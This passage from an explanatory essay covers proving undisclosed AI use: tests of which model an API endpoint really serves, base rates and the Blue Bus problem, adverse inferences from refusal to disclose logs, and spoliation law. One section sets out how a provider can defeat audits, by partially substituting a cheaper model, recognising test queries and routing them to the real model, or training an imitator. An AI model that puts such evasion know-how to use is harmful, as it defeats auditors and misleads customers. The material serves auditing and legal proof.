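A regulator pursuing one station has a harder task, because a test that wrongly finds a break in 5% of stations that changed nothing will pick out 500 of every 10,000 of them. Requiring two markers to break together removes many of these false positives, but fewer than if the markers were independent, because a manager who starts changing prices more often will probably also make smaller changes. A real break could also have a cause other than AI. A fixed rule such as "match the cheapest rival within five minutes" would affect all three markers, just as Cigna's table of codes could produce refusals in 1.2 seconds. The date of the break still narrows down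 which months of invoices and emails the regulator should demand.

### Testing which model a service runs

Some providers admit that they use AI but misstate which model they use. Many businesses sell access to a named model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the text of the reply.

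Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, many times each. Replies vary even when the model is the same, so the tester needs to know whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Gao and colleagues measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they match, and then calculated

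distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The tester can then shuffle the replies between the sets, recalculate the distance and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed to save money or altered to leave a watermark, meaning it detected the change in roughly three out of four trials. It detected every complete swap between unrelated models and about 75% of swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

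In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) at nine companies and found that 11 did not match the Llama weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

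A mismatch can occur even when the model is the right one, because providers often add a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the customer's request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only this prompt for five models, without altering their weights. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected the model in 10 of 15 trials. For three of the five models, a single blank space was enough to cause the error. Some of the 11 endpoints flagged in 2024 may therefore have been running the right model.

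Wang and colleagues tested a different signal. They offered each model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and recorded which one it chose over 1,000 requests. These choices distinguished all 630 pairs of models they tried, and hidden prompts caused only one false rejection in 15. On nine commercial endpoints, the method accepted seven, while the older test accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right, and Wang and colleagues warn that a rejection does not prove substitution or misconduct.

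The evidence against some unofficial resellers is stronger. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. The test used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that compares an endpoint's replies to a set of questions with those of known models, and 11 endpoints failed. At two of the services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

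Zhang, Jiang and their co-authors also built six endpoints whose true models they knew. The program wrongly rejected 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. If those rates hold in the market, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so error cannot explain 11 failures. That assumption is generous, because the team modelled its test substitutions on the ones it thought it had found.

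Poor performance did not reliably indicate a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers, yet the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Something was badly wrong with those endpoints, but if a customer had inferred from the scores alone that the model had been swapped, the fingerprint evidence would have contradicted them.

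### How a provider can defeat the tests

The easiest way to cheat is to substitute only some of the replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a compressed model supplied 20% of the replies, the power of the test from Gao and colleagues fell to about 5%. This is also the test's false positive rate, so it flagged cheating no more often than it flagged honest deployers.

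Newer tests solve much of this problem. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest change of settings shifts all the scores together, and the method corrects for that. A substitute model leaves a few replies that are still unusually surprising after the correction, and the tester counts them. With 200 requests, the method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups, and its false positive rate stayed below 7% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. In one of the other three setups, it caught nothing even with 400 requests. The tester must also be able to run the claimed model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5.

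*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) avoids that requirement by asking the service for random numbers, because each model's choices are biased in a distinctive way. In the median case, distinguishing a service with no substitution from one with 5% substitution took about 64 requests, and 40% substitution took about 8. The number of requests roughly doubles each time the substituted share halves, as long as the substitute gives some answers that the real model almost never gives. If the two models differ only slightly, halving the share quadruples the number of requests. The full audit used 80 requests and detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, excluding about a fifth of model pairs that were too similar to separate reliably.

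A provider can cheat more thoroughly by recognising the test requests and sending only those to the real model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this difficult by using ordinary-looking questions about obscure facts. It keeps questions to which the real model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong, and looks for a service that answers differently. The method caught all 155 substitutions tested, raised no false alarms in 16 controls, and flagged 7 of 28 commercial endpoints. The paper acknowledges that the method offers no security against a provider that can recognise every question.

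Fresh questions also help detect imitation. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's choice of tools on 48 tasks. The small model passed their test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. The test was weaker against partial substitution. A provider selling GPT-5.4 could have answered 60% of requests with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini and still passed.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. A processor with a protected area can certify which model it is running, and in their trial this cut a busy server's output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install and offer it, so it doesn't help if the provider refuses.

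Even a perfect test would cover only services that an outsider can query, and only at the time of the query. Of the 17 shadow APIs, four had closed by the time Zhang, Jiang and their co-authors wrote up their results. A customer who wanted to prove which model one of those four had run last year would have nothing to test. The patients in *Lokken* cannot query nH Predict at all.

### From the group to the individual

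A detector's error rates are not the probability that a flagged author used AI. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among those tested. Take a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 texts:

| AI-written texts | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
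|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. In the odds rule, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 in each, but the prior odds differ. In the second row, a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right because there are so many more human texts to flag by mistake. A university that screens every essay will therefore falsely accuse some honest students, even with a good detector.

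The same unreliable flags can still support a sound estimate for the group. In the second row the detector flags 189 of 10,000 texts, or 1.89%. Subtracting the 1% that it would flag anyway and dividing by the difference between its two rates gives

(1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 1%

which is the true AI share. This works only if the tester knows the false positive rate precisely. If the rate were really 1.89%, the same result would fit a collection with no AI text in it.

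Running the detector on more of the same author's work adds less evidence than it appears to. If the author's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the tool will make the same mistake on every article. The pre-ChatGPT articles mattered at Dartmouth because they tested for that mistake.

### The Blue Bus problem

Even a high probability may not be enough in court if it comes only from a group rate. In a well-known puzzle, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. She can't say whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people think she should lose a suit against the company, even though that figure alone would be enough if the civil standard only means "more likely than not".

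The puzzle comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which Massachusetts's highest court decided in 1945. The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on the street where Betty Smith crashed, but other buses could have used the street. The court held that odds somewhat in her favour were not enough to take the case to a jury. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, made the blue bus version famous in his 1971 article *Trial by Mathematics*.

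In a hypothetical AI equivalent, a patient shows that 80% of insurers in her state run an algorithm on claims like hers, and offers no other evidence. Her insurer denies running one.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such evidence lacks the right causal connection to the event. A witness normally reports a blue bus because the bus was blue, but the company's market share would have been 80% whichever bus caused the crash. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a similar point using the concept of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. They connected this to incentives, since the company's drivers gain nothing by driving carefully on a given night if market share decides liability. Likewise, an insurer that kept algorithms away from its claims would still lose to the patient, because the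 80% figure describes the other insurers too.

Another objection is that the errors all fall on the same company. Each verdict is probably right, but if courts follow the 80% figure in every case without further evidence, Blue Bus pays for all the crashes involving an unidentified bus and its competitors pay for none.

Another objection is that a claimant who brings only a statistic has probably not looked for better evidence, or has looked and disliked what she found. This objection has some force when the events happened on a public street, where there may have been witnesses, but much less when the better evidence is a log on the defendant's server.

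The main reply is that all evidence is statistical. We trust an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. If they are right 80% of the time, the witness's testimony seems no stronger than the bus figure. Courts also convict people on DNA matches, whose strength explicitly depends on how rarely a stranger would match. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer similarly argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people often prefer "individual" evidence because they don't notice the generalisations behind it.

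The reply works against anyone who says that courts should not rely on probabilities, but it does not remove the difference that Thomson and Enoch's group identified. A DNA test would probably have given a different result if the defendant had not left the sample, while a defendant's market share would be the same whether or not it caused the harm. In the odds rule, market share therefore belongs in the prior odds and a DNA match in the likelihood ratio. The courts' reluctance is best understood as a refusal to let a claimant win on the prior odds alone.

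American courts have not been completely consistent about this. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1979), ice fell from a truck with a Hertz logo and injured a driver. Hertz owned 90% of the trucks with that logo, and a Michigan appeals court let the case proceed. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. That rule spreads the errors across the industry, but it depends on agreement that each defendant sold the drug, so it would not help against an insurer that denies having an algorithm.

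Most of the methods above rely on evidence from the defendant's own output rather than on a group rate alone. A detector's flag, a break in a station's prices and a fingerprint from an endpoint would each probably have been different if the accusation were false. These methods can be wrong, but a court can deal with that by examining their error rates.

A corpus estimate is stronger evidence of a deployer's general practice than of how any one document was written. Suppose that 17% of the sentences in a benefits agency's letters are estimated to be AI-written. If the agency says it uses no AI, the estimate is evidence against that claim drawn from the agency's own conduct, and a regulator could act on it without identifying a single AI-written letter. For one claimant trying to prove that AI was used in their letter, 17% is only a base rate and falls far short of the civil standard of proof.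 Even a figure of 80% would run into the Blue Bus objection.

The claimant would do better to combine the two kinds of evidence. If AI wrote 17% of the letters and the detector described earlier flags hers, the probability that AI wrote it is about 95%. But the 17% estimate is for sentences, not letters. If the agency's staff use AI for a paragraph or two in most letters, nearly every letter could contain some AI text even though AI wrote almost none of them in full. She would then have good evidence that AI wrote part of her letter, but would still have to show that it affected the decision.

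## Drawing an adverse inference from silence or refusal

The claimant whose letter the detector flagged could use the agency's log for her file to settle whether the agency used AI. If the agency has the log but will not produce it, she can ask the court to draw an adverse inference, which means the court counts a party's failure to produce a document, a witness or an answer against that party.

Lawyers use "adverse inference" for two things. The first is ordinary reasoning from conduct, in which the judge considers why a party would withhold a record and treats the most likely reason as evidence. This requires no court order, and its strength depends on the facts. The second is a sanction for disobeying an order. Under Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court can direct that a fact "be taken as established" against a party that has defied a disclosure order,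 without having to find that the fact is probably true. It can also give judgment against that party.

A sanction can therefore establish AI use outright, though only for that lawsuit. But the court must first have ordered disclosure, and a claimant caught in the Catch-22 over access may never get an order. In *Lokken*, Magistrate Judge Elkins refused to order disclosure about policies at inpatient rehabilitation facilities, so UnitedHealth violated no order by withholding those records.

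### The argument from silence

English courts have reasoned from silence for at least three centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep found a jewel and took it to a jeweller's shop, which removed it from its socket and refused to return it. Nobody could value the jewel because the jeweller was hiding it, so people in the trade told the jury what the finest jewel that fitted the socket would be worth. Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* quotes the direction to the jury to "presume the strongest against him" unless the jeweller produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the best quality.

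The sweep had other evidence that the shop took his jewel. The inference settled only how much it was worth, and the size of the socket limited even that. The closest equivalent in an AI case is a deployer that admits running a tool but hides its error rate. Using silence to prove that the deployer ran the tool at all asks more of the argument, which goes as follows:

1. The deployer has a record that would show whether it used AI.
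2. It would produce the record if the record helped its case.
3. It has no other good reason to withhold the record.
4. So the record probably hurts its case.

Each premise can be false. Some systems keep no logs, and some deployers delete the logs they have. A company with a strong defence may decide that searching its archives isn't worth the cost. It may also withhold evidence to protect secrets, which is the most common excuse and the hardest to dismiss.

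Even if all three premises hold, they do not establish that the deployer used AI. A record can hurt a deployer in other ways, for instance by showing that an employee refused the claim without opening the file. The claimant still needs some reason to think that the record would reveal AI use.

### When silence reveals everything

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that silence can reveal everything under strict conditions. Their argument was about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but it also fits deployers whose logs record what share of their decisions AI made.

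Suppose these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a regulator assumes that any silent deployer has the average share of all the silent ones. If nobody discloses, the regulator assumes 50%, and every deployer below 50% gains by opening its logs. The remaining silent deployers have shares between 50% and 100%, so the regulator assumes 75%, and those below 75% open their logs too. This continues until only deployers at 100% have nothing to gain from disclosure, so the regulator can infer that any deployer still silent has a share of 100%.

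For this to work, the regulator must know that the deployer has the logs, and the deployer must be able to withhold them but not forge them. Disclosure must cost nothing. The regulator must treat silence with suspicion, and the deployer must expect that suspicion.

The result is much weaker if disclosure harms the deployer in other ways. Suppose opening the logs would help competitors, harming a deployer as much as a rise of 30 percentage points in the regulator's estimate. Deployers whose share is above 40% then stay silent, so the regulator can conclude only that a silent deployer's share is between 40% and 100%, with an average of 70%. Doubt about whether the logs exist has a similar effect, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985, because the regulator can't tell a deployer with damaging logs from one with none.

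People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments published by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in 2021, players with unfavourable numbers often withheld them, and the other players' guesses about those numbers were too favourable.

A deployer that did not use AI also has trouble proving it, because there was no run to log. It can offer only indirect evidence, such as an employee's notes on the file. If that evidence is thin or expensive to collect, the deployer may stay silent even though it is innocent.

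### Putting odds on a refusal

A court can use the odds rule to measure how much these excuses matter. In an invented example, the court starts from even odds that a deployer used AI, as if the deployer were drawn at random from 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users. Nine in ten users refuse to open their records. Among non-users, one in ten refuses if the records contain no trade secrets, and six in ten refuse if they do.

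| Records requested | Users who refuse | Non-users who refuse | Probability that a refuser used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade secrets | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Trade secrets | 900 | 600 | 60% |

Deployers that used AI refuse equally often in both rows. The refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9 in the first row and only 1.5 in the second, because trade secrecy there gives many innocent deployers a reason to refuse. A claimant should therefore spend less effort arguing that a guilty deployer would hide its logs, which nobody doubts, and more effort showing that an innocent one would have opened them. Evidence that the deployer had shown similar logs to a customer or an auditor would help.

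The 60% figure appears to meet the civil standard only because the example starts at 50%, where any evidence of AI use, however weak, would be enough. If the judge initially puts the chance of AI use at 20%, the same refusals raise it to 69% when the company has no trade secrets to protect and 27% when it does. If a company refuses every request for its records as a matter of policy, its refusal in one case is not evidence that it used AI.

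### What English courts require

Lord Justice Brooke set out the usual English principles in *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998). If a witness who probably knows something important stays away or says nothing, a court may draw an inference that strengthens the other side's evidence or weakens that of the party who should have called the witness. But the party asking for the inference must first have produced some evidence on the point, "however weak". A good explanation for the absence or silence defeats the inference, and a credible but incomplete one may reduce its effect.

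The odds justify requiring some initial evidence. If a claimant picks a company at random and only 1 in 100 such companies uses AI for the task, a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of AI use to only 8%. Without this requirement, anyone could accuse a company of using AI, demand its logs and win when it refused.

The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021). Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial or technical jobs at Royal Mail and claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail called none of the people who had rejected him. It relied on testimony from two managers who knew how recruitment generally worked but not why he had been rejected.

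Efobi's lawyers asked the employment tribunal to infer that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters knew Efobi's race. The tribunal drew neither inference, and the Supreme Court found no error in that. Lord Leggatt's judgment says that whether to draw an inference from a witness's absence is a matter of "ordinary rationality", and warns against turning it into a set of legal rules. A tribunal should first identify the precise inference it is being asked to draw. It should then consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could have said, what other evidence there was and how much the point mattered.

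Lord Leggatt saw no reason to think that Royal Mail was hiding anything. Its recruiters had to sift thousands of applications, and a company need not call a witness just because that person might remember something useful to its opponent. Even if drawn, the inferences would not have been enough, since a difference in race and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible.

A deployer could use this reasoning to justify calling a manager to describe its review process in general, instead of the employee who handled the claimant's file. The argument is weaker if the missing evidence is a log, because the deployer can look up the entry and does not have to guess what an employee may remember. The claimant should also keep the inference narrow. A log could confirm or refute the claim "A coordinator opened the nH Predict forecast before this patient's review", but "AI denied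 the care" also requires proof that the forecast influenced the denial.

Under *Efobi*, a rule specific to discrimination claims requires a tribunal to ignore the employer's failure to explain its decision when deciding whether the claimant has made an initial case. The tribunal may still draw an inference from a witness's absence. Letwin and Rendall-Neal, in their paper *Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, criticise the court for not directly addressing whether the law should restrict the evidence this way. The restriction could harm a rejected applicant who suspects biased screening software, because the lack of an explanation may be the most suspicious thing about the rejection.

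Later the same year, the High Court stated the requirements in an easily applied form. According to 33 Bedford Row's *Court drawing an adverse inference from the failure of a party*, the judge in *Ahuja* required the party seeking the inference to show that its opponent could have called a particular witness with material evidence, to identify the inference, and to explain why the other evidence justifies it.

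Courts can decline to draw an adverse inference even when one side knows far more than the other. In *Manzi v King's College Hospital* (2018), a patient argued that it was unjust to have to contend with "calculated silence", as Clinical Negligence Blog's *Witnesses of fact* (2018) reports, but she lost on this point. Mondaq's *Drawing an adverse inference from absent witnesses* explains that the missing witness had played only a "tangential" role, that the hospital trust had not called the witness for reasons of proportionality, and that the patient could have done so herself. At least the last of these reasons would rarely apply to a deployer's logs, because a claimant cannot call a log as a witness.

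### Taking away the excuse of secrecy

A deployer has an obvious reason not to give its logs to an opponent or a competitor. It has much less reason to refuse a neutral expert who is bound to secrecy and reports only whether an AI system processed a particular file. Cen and colleagues include this kind of review among the substitutes that a deployer may offer. Refusing it is stronger evidence of AI use than refusing to hand over the logs.

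In the trade-secrets example, 600 of the 1,000 non-users refused to open their records. If confidential inspection reassures 500 of them, so that only 100 still refuse, and 900 users refuse as before, the probability that a refuser used AI rises from 60% back to 90%. Honest deployers who accept get a chance to clear themselves. If a deployer that used AI accepts, the expert may find the log entry, in which case the claimant no longer needs an inference.

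A court would also have to address the deployer's other reasons for refusing. It could limit the search to certain dates, decide who pays for it, and tell the expert to ignore other customers' files. A deployer that still refused would have to explain what harm it feared from the search.

### The ruler of Dubai and Pegasus

England's High Court used confidential inspection in a spyware dispute between Princess Haya bint Al Hussein and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. They were in court over the welfare of their two children. She alleged that his agents had used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, against six phones belonging to her, two of her solicitors and three of her staff. Pegasus is not AI, but like a claimant alleging undisclosed AI use, she had to prove that somebody had run the software and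 who it was.

*Re Al M (Fact-finding)* (McFarlane, 2021) describes two warnings that reached Princess Haya's solicitor, Baroness Shackleton, on 5 August 2020. One came from William Marczak, a researcher at the Canadian group Citizen Lab. While monitoring an activist's phone for Pegasus spyware, he had noticed the law firm's internet address communicating with the same suspicious servers as the phone. The other came from Cherie Blair, a barrister who advised NSO, Pegasus's maker. A senior manager at NSO had told Blair that someone might have misused its software against Shackleton and the princess.

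Marczak examined the phones and found apps with strange names that had tried to open the same few built-in apps. Three of the phones also had links to Pegasus servers. The network log at the princess's home recorded 265 megabytes leaving her phone, about as much as 24 hours of voice recordings.

Marczak believed that NSO did not know about one of his ways of recognising Pegasus servers, and he declined to disclose it to the sheikh's lawyers or the court. The court therefore had the details given to a neutral expert, Alastair Beresford, a professor of computer security at Cambridge. Beresford concluded that the method was sound and would make few errors, and the sheikh's lawyers could cross-examine him. A court could protect a deployer's secrets in the same way, although here the secret belonged to the accuser's expert.

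The inspection nearly went wrong because the experts did not know what traces to look for. The first neutral expert, a company called IntaForensics, found no evidence of surveillance, and neither did Beresford in his first report. The court had deliberately kept Marczak's statement from both until they had examined the data. After reading it, IntaForensics withdrew its findings and said it could not continue, while Beresford confirmed most of the technical detail. An expert who finds no sign of AI on a deployer's servers may have missed the evidence for the same reason, unless somebody has explained where the system keeps its logs.

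Beresford also had to trust that Marczak had collected some of the data correctly. If a deployer chooses which files the expert sees, the expert can vouch only for those files.

The sheikh filed no evidence. His lawyers would neither confirm nor deny that the UAE had a contract with NSO. The court let him consult a confidential technical adviser. It also said it would look favourably on a request for his own expert, who would report openly, but he never asked for one. BBC News' *Princess Haya* reports that he denied any knowledge of the hacking.

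Sir Andrew McFarlane, the judge, kept the burden of proof on the princess throughout and said that the lack of evidence from the sheikh "does not, I repeat, prove the case". It meant only that there was nothing to weigh against her evidence. He was right to treat a refusal to discuss national security this way. A government might refuse to confirm or deny that it had Pegasus whether or not it did, so the refusal barely changes the odds that it had it.

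McFarlane found that someone had hacked, or at least tried to hack, all six phones. He considered the phone data sufficient proof, and NSO's behaviour supported the finding. After an investigation, the company had ended its contract with the customer involved, which probably cost it tens of millions of dollars.

The evidence linking the sheikh to the hacking was circumstantial. NSO sold only to states, nobody but the parents and children had so close an interest in the case, and the court had already found that he used state security services against his daughter Princess Latifa. His lawyers had suggested at different times that Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia or Jordan was responsible, without evidence for any of them. McFarlane thought these suggestions might have had some force under the criminal standard but had none on the balance of probabilities. He found that agents of the sheikh, Dubai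 or the UAE had done the hacking with the sheikh's express or implied authority.

The princess had a strong case even without an inference from the sheikh's silence, because she had her own phones and network log to examine. But when an AI system drafts a benefits letter, it leaves its traces on the agency's computers, where the recipient cannot look for them.

### When NSO withheld its code

WhatsApp sued NSO itself in California in October 2019, alleging that it had used WhatsApp's system to send spyware to about 1,400 phones and other devices. *WhatsApp v NSO Group* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a long dispute over the Pegasus source code.

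NSO said Israeli restrictions prevented it from producing the code. In November 2023, Judge Phyllis Hamilton weighed those restrictions against WhatsApp's needs and held that NSO must still produce information that was sufficiently specific and important. In February 2024, she rejected NSO's offer to reveal only how Pegasus installed itself, and she ordered the company to produce information on the software's "full functionality". A few months later, she clarified that this included the code.

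NSO then provided code from a single Amazon server, which only Israeli citizens could view, and only in Israel. At the sanctions hearing, one of WhatsApp's lawyers complained that "the defendants have not produced the computer code in this case", according to Courthouse News. Hamilton agreed that NSO had repeatedly disobeyed her orders. She thought judgment without a trial might be justified but preferred a milder sanction, and left the harsher one available in case WhatsApp could not otherwise prove its claims.

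Pegasus messages had passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019, but NSO argued that WhatsApp had chosen the servers. The missing code would have shown how the servers were chosen. As a sanction, Hamilton therefore took as established the narrow fact that NSO had targeted those servers on purpose. This supported the court's power to hear the case and a claim under California's computer crime law, although she thought the evidence of California servers was probably enough for that claim even without the sanction.

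The sanction did not establish that anyone had used Pegasus. NSO did not dispute that its software had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers and caused Pegasus to install itself on phones. It argued that its government customers operated the system and that its own conduct was lawful. WhatsApp's requested sanctions included a finding about NSO's customers' use of Pegasus, but Hamilton found NSO liable without needing that finding.

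The same order contains an ordinary inference. WhatsApp's terms forbade users to reverse-engineer its software, and NSO suggested that it might have done so before agreeing to them. It did not say when, and it withheld information about the phones it had used to create accounts. Hamilton concluded that NSO must have obtained the software before reverse-engineering it, and that it had not plausibly explained how it could have obtained it without accepting the terms. NSO's refusal to give this information counted against it because common sense already suggested the same conclusion.

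The remaining trial concerned only damages. WhatsApp won it, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* by Davis Polk, which represented WhatsApp. In May 2025, the jury awarded about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages, which Hamilton cut to about $4 million in October.

An American court could use the same power to establish AI use. If a deployer refused a judge's order to produce the access history of one patient's file, the judge could treat it as established that an AI system had processed the file. The US Supreme Court approved a similar step in *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinee* (1982), where foreign insurers refused to produce records about their contacts with Pennsylvania. The trial court could treat those contacts as established because the refusal supported a presumption that the insurers had no real defence on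 that issue. The sanction must be just and relate to the withheld evidence, so a refusal to produce one patient's access history would not justify a finding about every patient.

### Exclusive control, and a regulator's version

Sometimes one side controls all the evidence but has not defied any order. The International Court of Justice dealt with this in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case. Mines in Albanian waters had struck two British destroyers in 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors, and Britain had to prove that Albania was responsible.

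The court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because such control can make direct proof impossible to obtain, the victim may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. Without determining who had laid them, the court found that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

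In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld a set of naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' actions showed. The case helps a claimant argue that indirect evidence should be enough when the deployer controls the rest, but it gives much less support to the claim that a refusal is itself strong evidence.

American trade law goes further. The Commerce Department investigates whether foreign firms sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices or benefit from unfair subsidies, and it depends on those firms for data on their prices and costs. Under 19 U.S.C. § 1677e, if a firm withholds necessary information, the department fills the gap with other available facts. If the firm has also failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability", the department may choose the facts least favorable to the firm. These can come from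 the complaint that started the investigation, though the department must check this second-hand information against independent sources where practicable.

An AI regulator with this power could ask for a deployer's logs and, if the deployer refused, rely on the facts in its file that most strongly suggested AI use, such as an invoice for the software or a corpus estimate. The threat of this would encourage disclosure. But the trade statute mainly helps set the size of a duty on goods that everyone agrees the firm sold, much as the jury in *Armory* valued a jewel that the shop had certainly taken.

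In *Guizhou Tyre v. United States* (2018), the US Court of International Trade told the department to reconsider a finding of use that it had reached through this power. The department had inferred that Chinese exporters benefited from a state credit programme because China's government would not explain how the programme worked. But the exporters had evidence that their American customers had never used it. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by holding a software supplier's silence against a deployer that had opened its own records.

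### Objections to using silence as proof

A party sometimes has a legal right to refuse. Legal privilege, for example, protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. English courts have declined to draw an adverse inference from a claim of privilege since *Wentworth v Lloyd* (1864), and American courts generally do the same. Privilege would offer little protection if claiming it counted as evidence of guilt, and innocent clients value confidential advice as much as guilty ones do.

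Privilege should not usually protect the log, because a log that a system created in the ordinary course of business does not become privileged when the deployer sends a copy to its lawyers. Internal investigations are harder. If a company's lawyers interview its staff about what an AI system did, their notes may well be privileged, and a court should not draw an adverse inference from the company's decision to keep them confidential. It could still draw one if the company also withheld the log.

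The privilege against self-incrimination protects people from having to give evidence that could help convict them. In American criminal trials, *Griffin v. California* (1965) forbids prosecutors to treat the defendant's silence as evidence of guilt. *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) allows an adverse inference from silence in civil proceedings when there is other evidence against the silent party. American companies do not have the privilege against self-incrimination, so a corporate deployer cannot use it to withhold logs, although an employee may refuse to testify. English criminal courts may draw inferences from silence in some circumstances under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, but they cannot convict on such an inference alone.

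Another danger is that an inference will replace the rest of the evidence. A widower tried this in the Court of Appeal in *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett’s Garage* (2025). His wife, who had worked in an office near a garage workshop, died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The trial judge found that her job had increased her risk by 0.1% or less, too little for the claim to succeed. The widower argued that because the garage had no air monitoring records, the judge should have accepted his expert's much higher estimate of her exposure.

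Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) reproduces the Court of Appeal's reasons for rejecting this. It was not clear that the garage should still have had such records. More importantly, the higher estimate rested on factual assumptions that the judge had rejected after hearing the evidence, including that a mechanic who worked with asbestos one day a week had breathed in the dust for all eight hours of that day. An adverse inference could not require the judge to ignore his own findings. The court thought such inferences most useful when the parties give conflicting accounts and one has made it harder for the other to produce evidence.

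The same limit would protect a deployer whose employee testified convincingly, with dated notes, that she had decided a claim herself. The deployer's refusal to disclose its logs would be a reason to examine her account more critically, but the court would not have to reject it or find that AI made the decision.

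## Records that were destroyed or never made

A refusal to hand over a log counts against a deployer only if the log exists. The deployer may instead answer that it has no log for the claimant's file, and that could be true for any of four reasons:

- Somebody destroyed the log to hide what it contained.
- The deployer lost it through carelessness.
- The system deleted it on a routine schedule.
- The system never made one.

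Spoliation is the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Routine deletion becomes spoliation if the deployer lets it continue after that duty begins. A deployer cannot spoliate logs that its system never kept.

The reason for the gap also affects how strongly it supports a finding of AI use. A deployer that empties its logs every 30 days does so whether or not they mention the claimant, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the missing logs don't change the odds of AI use. Careless loss is usually no more informative. Deliberate destruction can be strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of deployers that used AI wipe the relevant logs after a complaint, but only 1% of those that did not. A judge who initially put the probability of AI use at 20% would then raise it to 71%. Even then, there may be another explanation. In *Ayinde*, Sarah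 Forey said she deleted her list on a colleague's advice.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. The current version took effect on 1 December 2015. Ward and Smith's *Spoiler Alert* notes that the rule does not cover paper or other tangible evidence. A court may therefore treat a shredded printout differently from the deleted file.

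The judge first asks whether the party had a duty to preserve the information. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the rule creates no such duty and relies on the one in earlier case law. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court for New York held that the duty begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to litigation, even if no lawsuit has started. The party must then suspend routine deletion of whatever may be relevant, a step known as a litigation hold.

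Next, the judge asks whether the party took reasonable steps to keep the information. Rule 37(e) does not require perfection, so a company that loses a log in a flood has not necessarily broken it. The judge then asks whether the information can be replaced, for instance from a backup or a supplier's copy. If it can, the rule provides no sanction, although the judge can still order the party to retrieve the copy.

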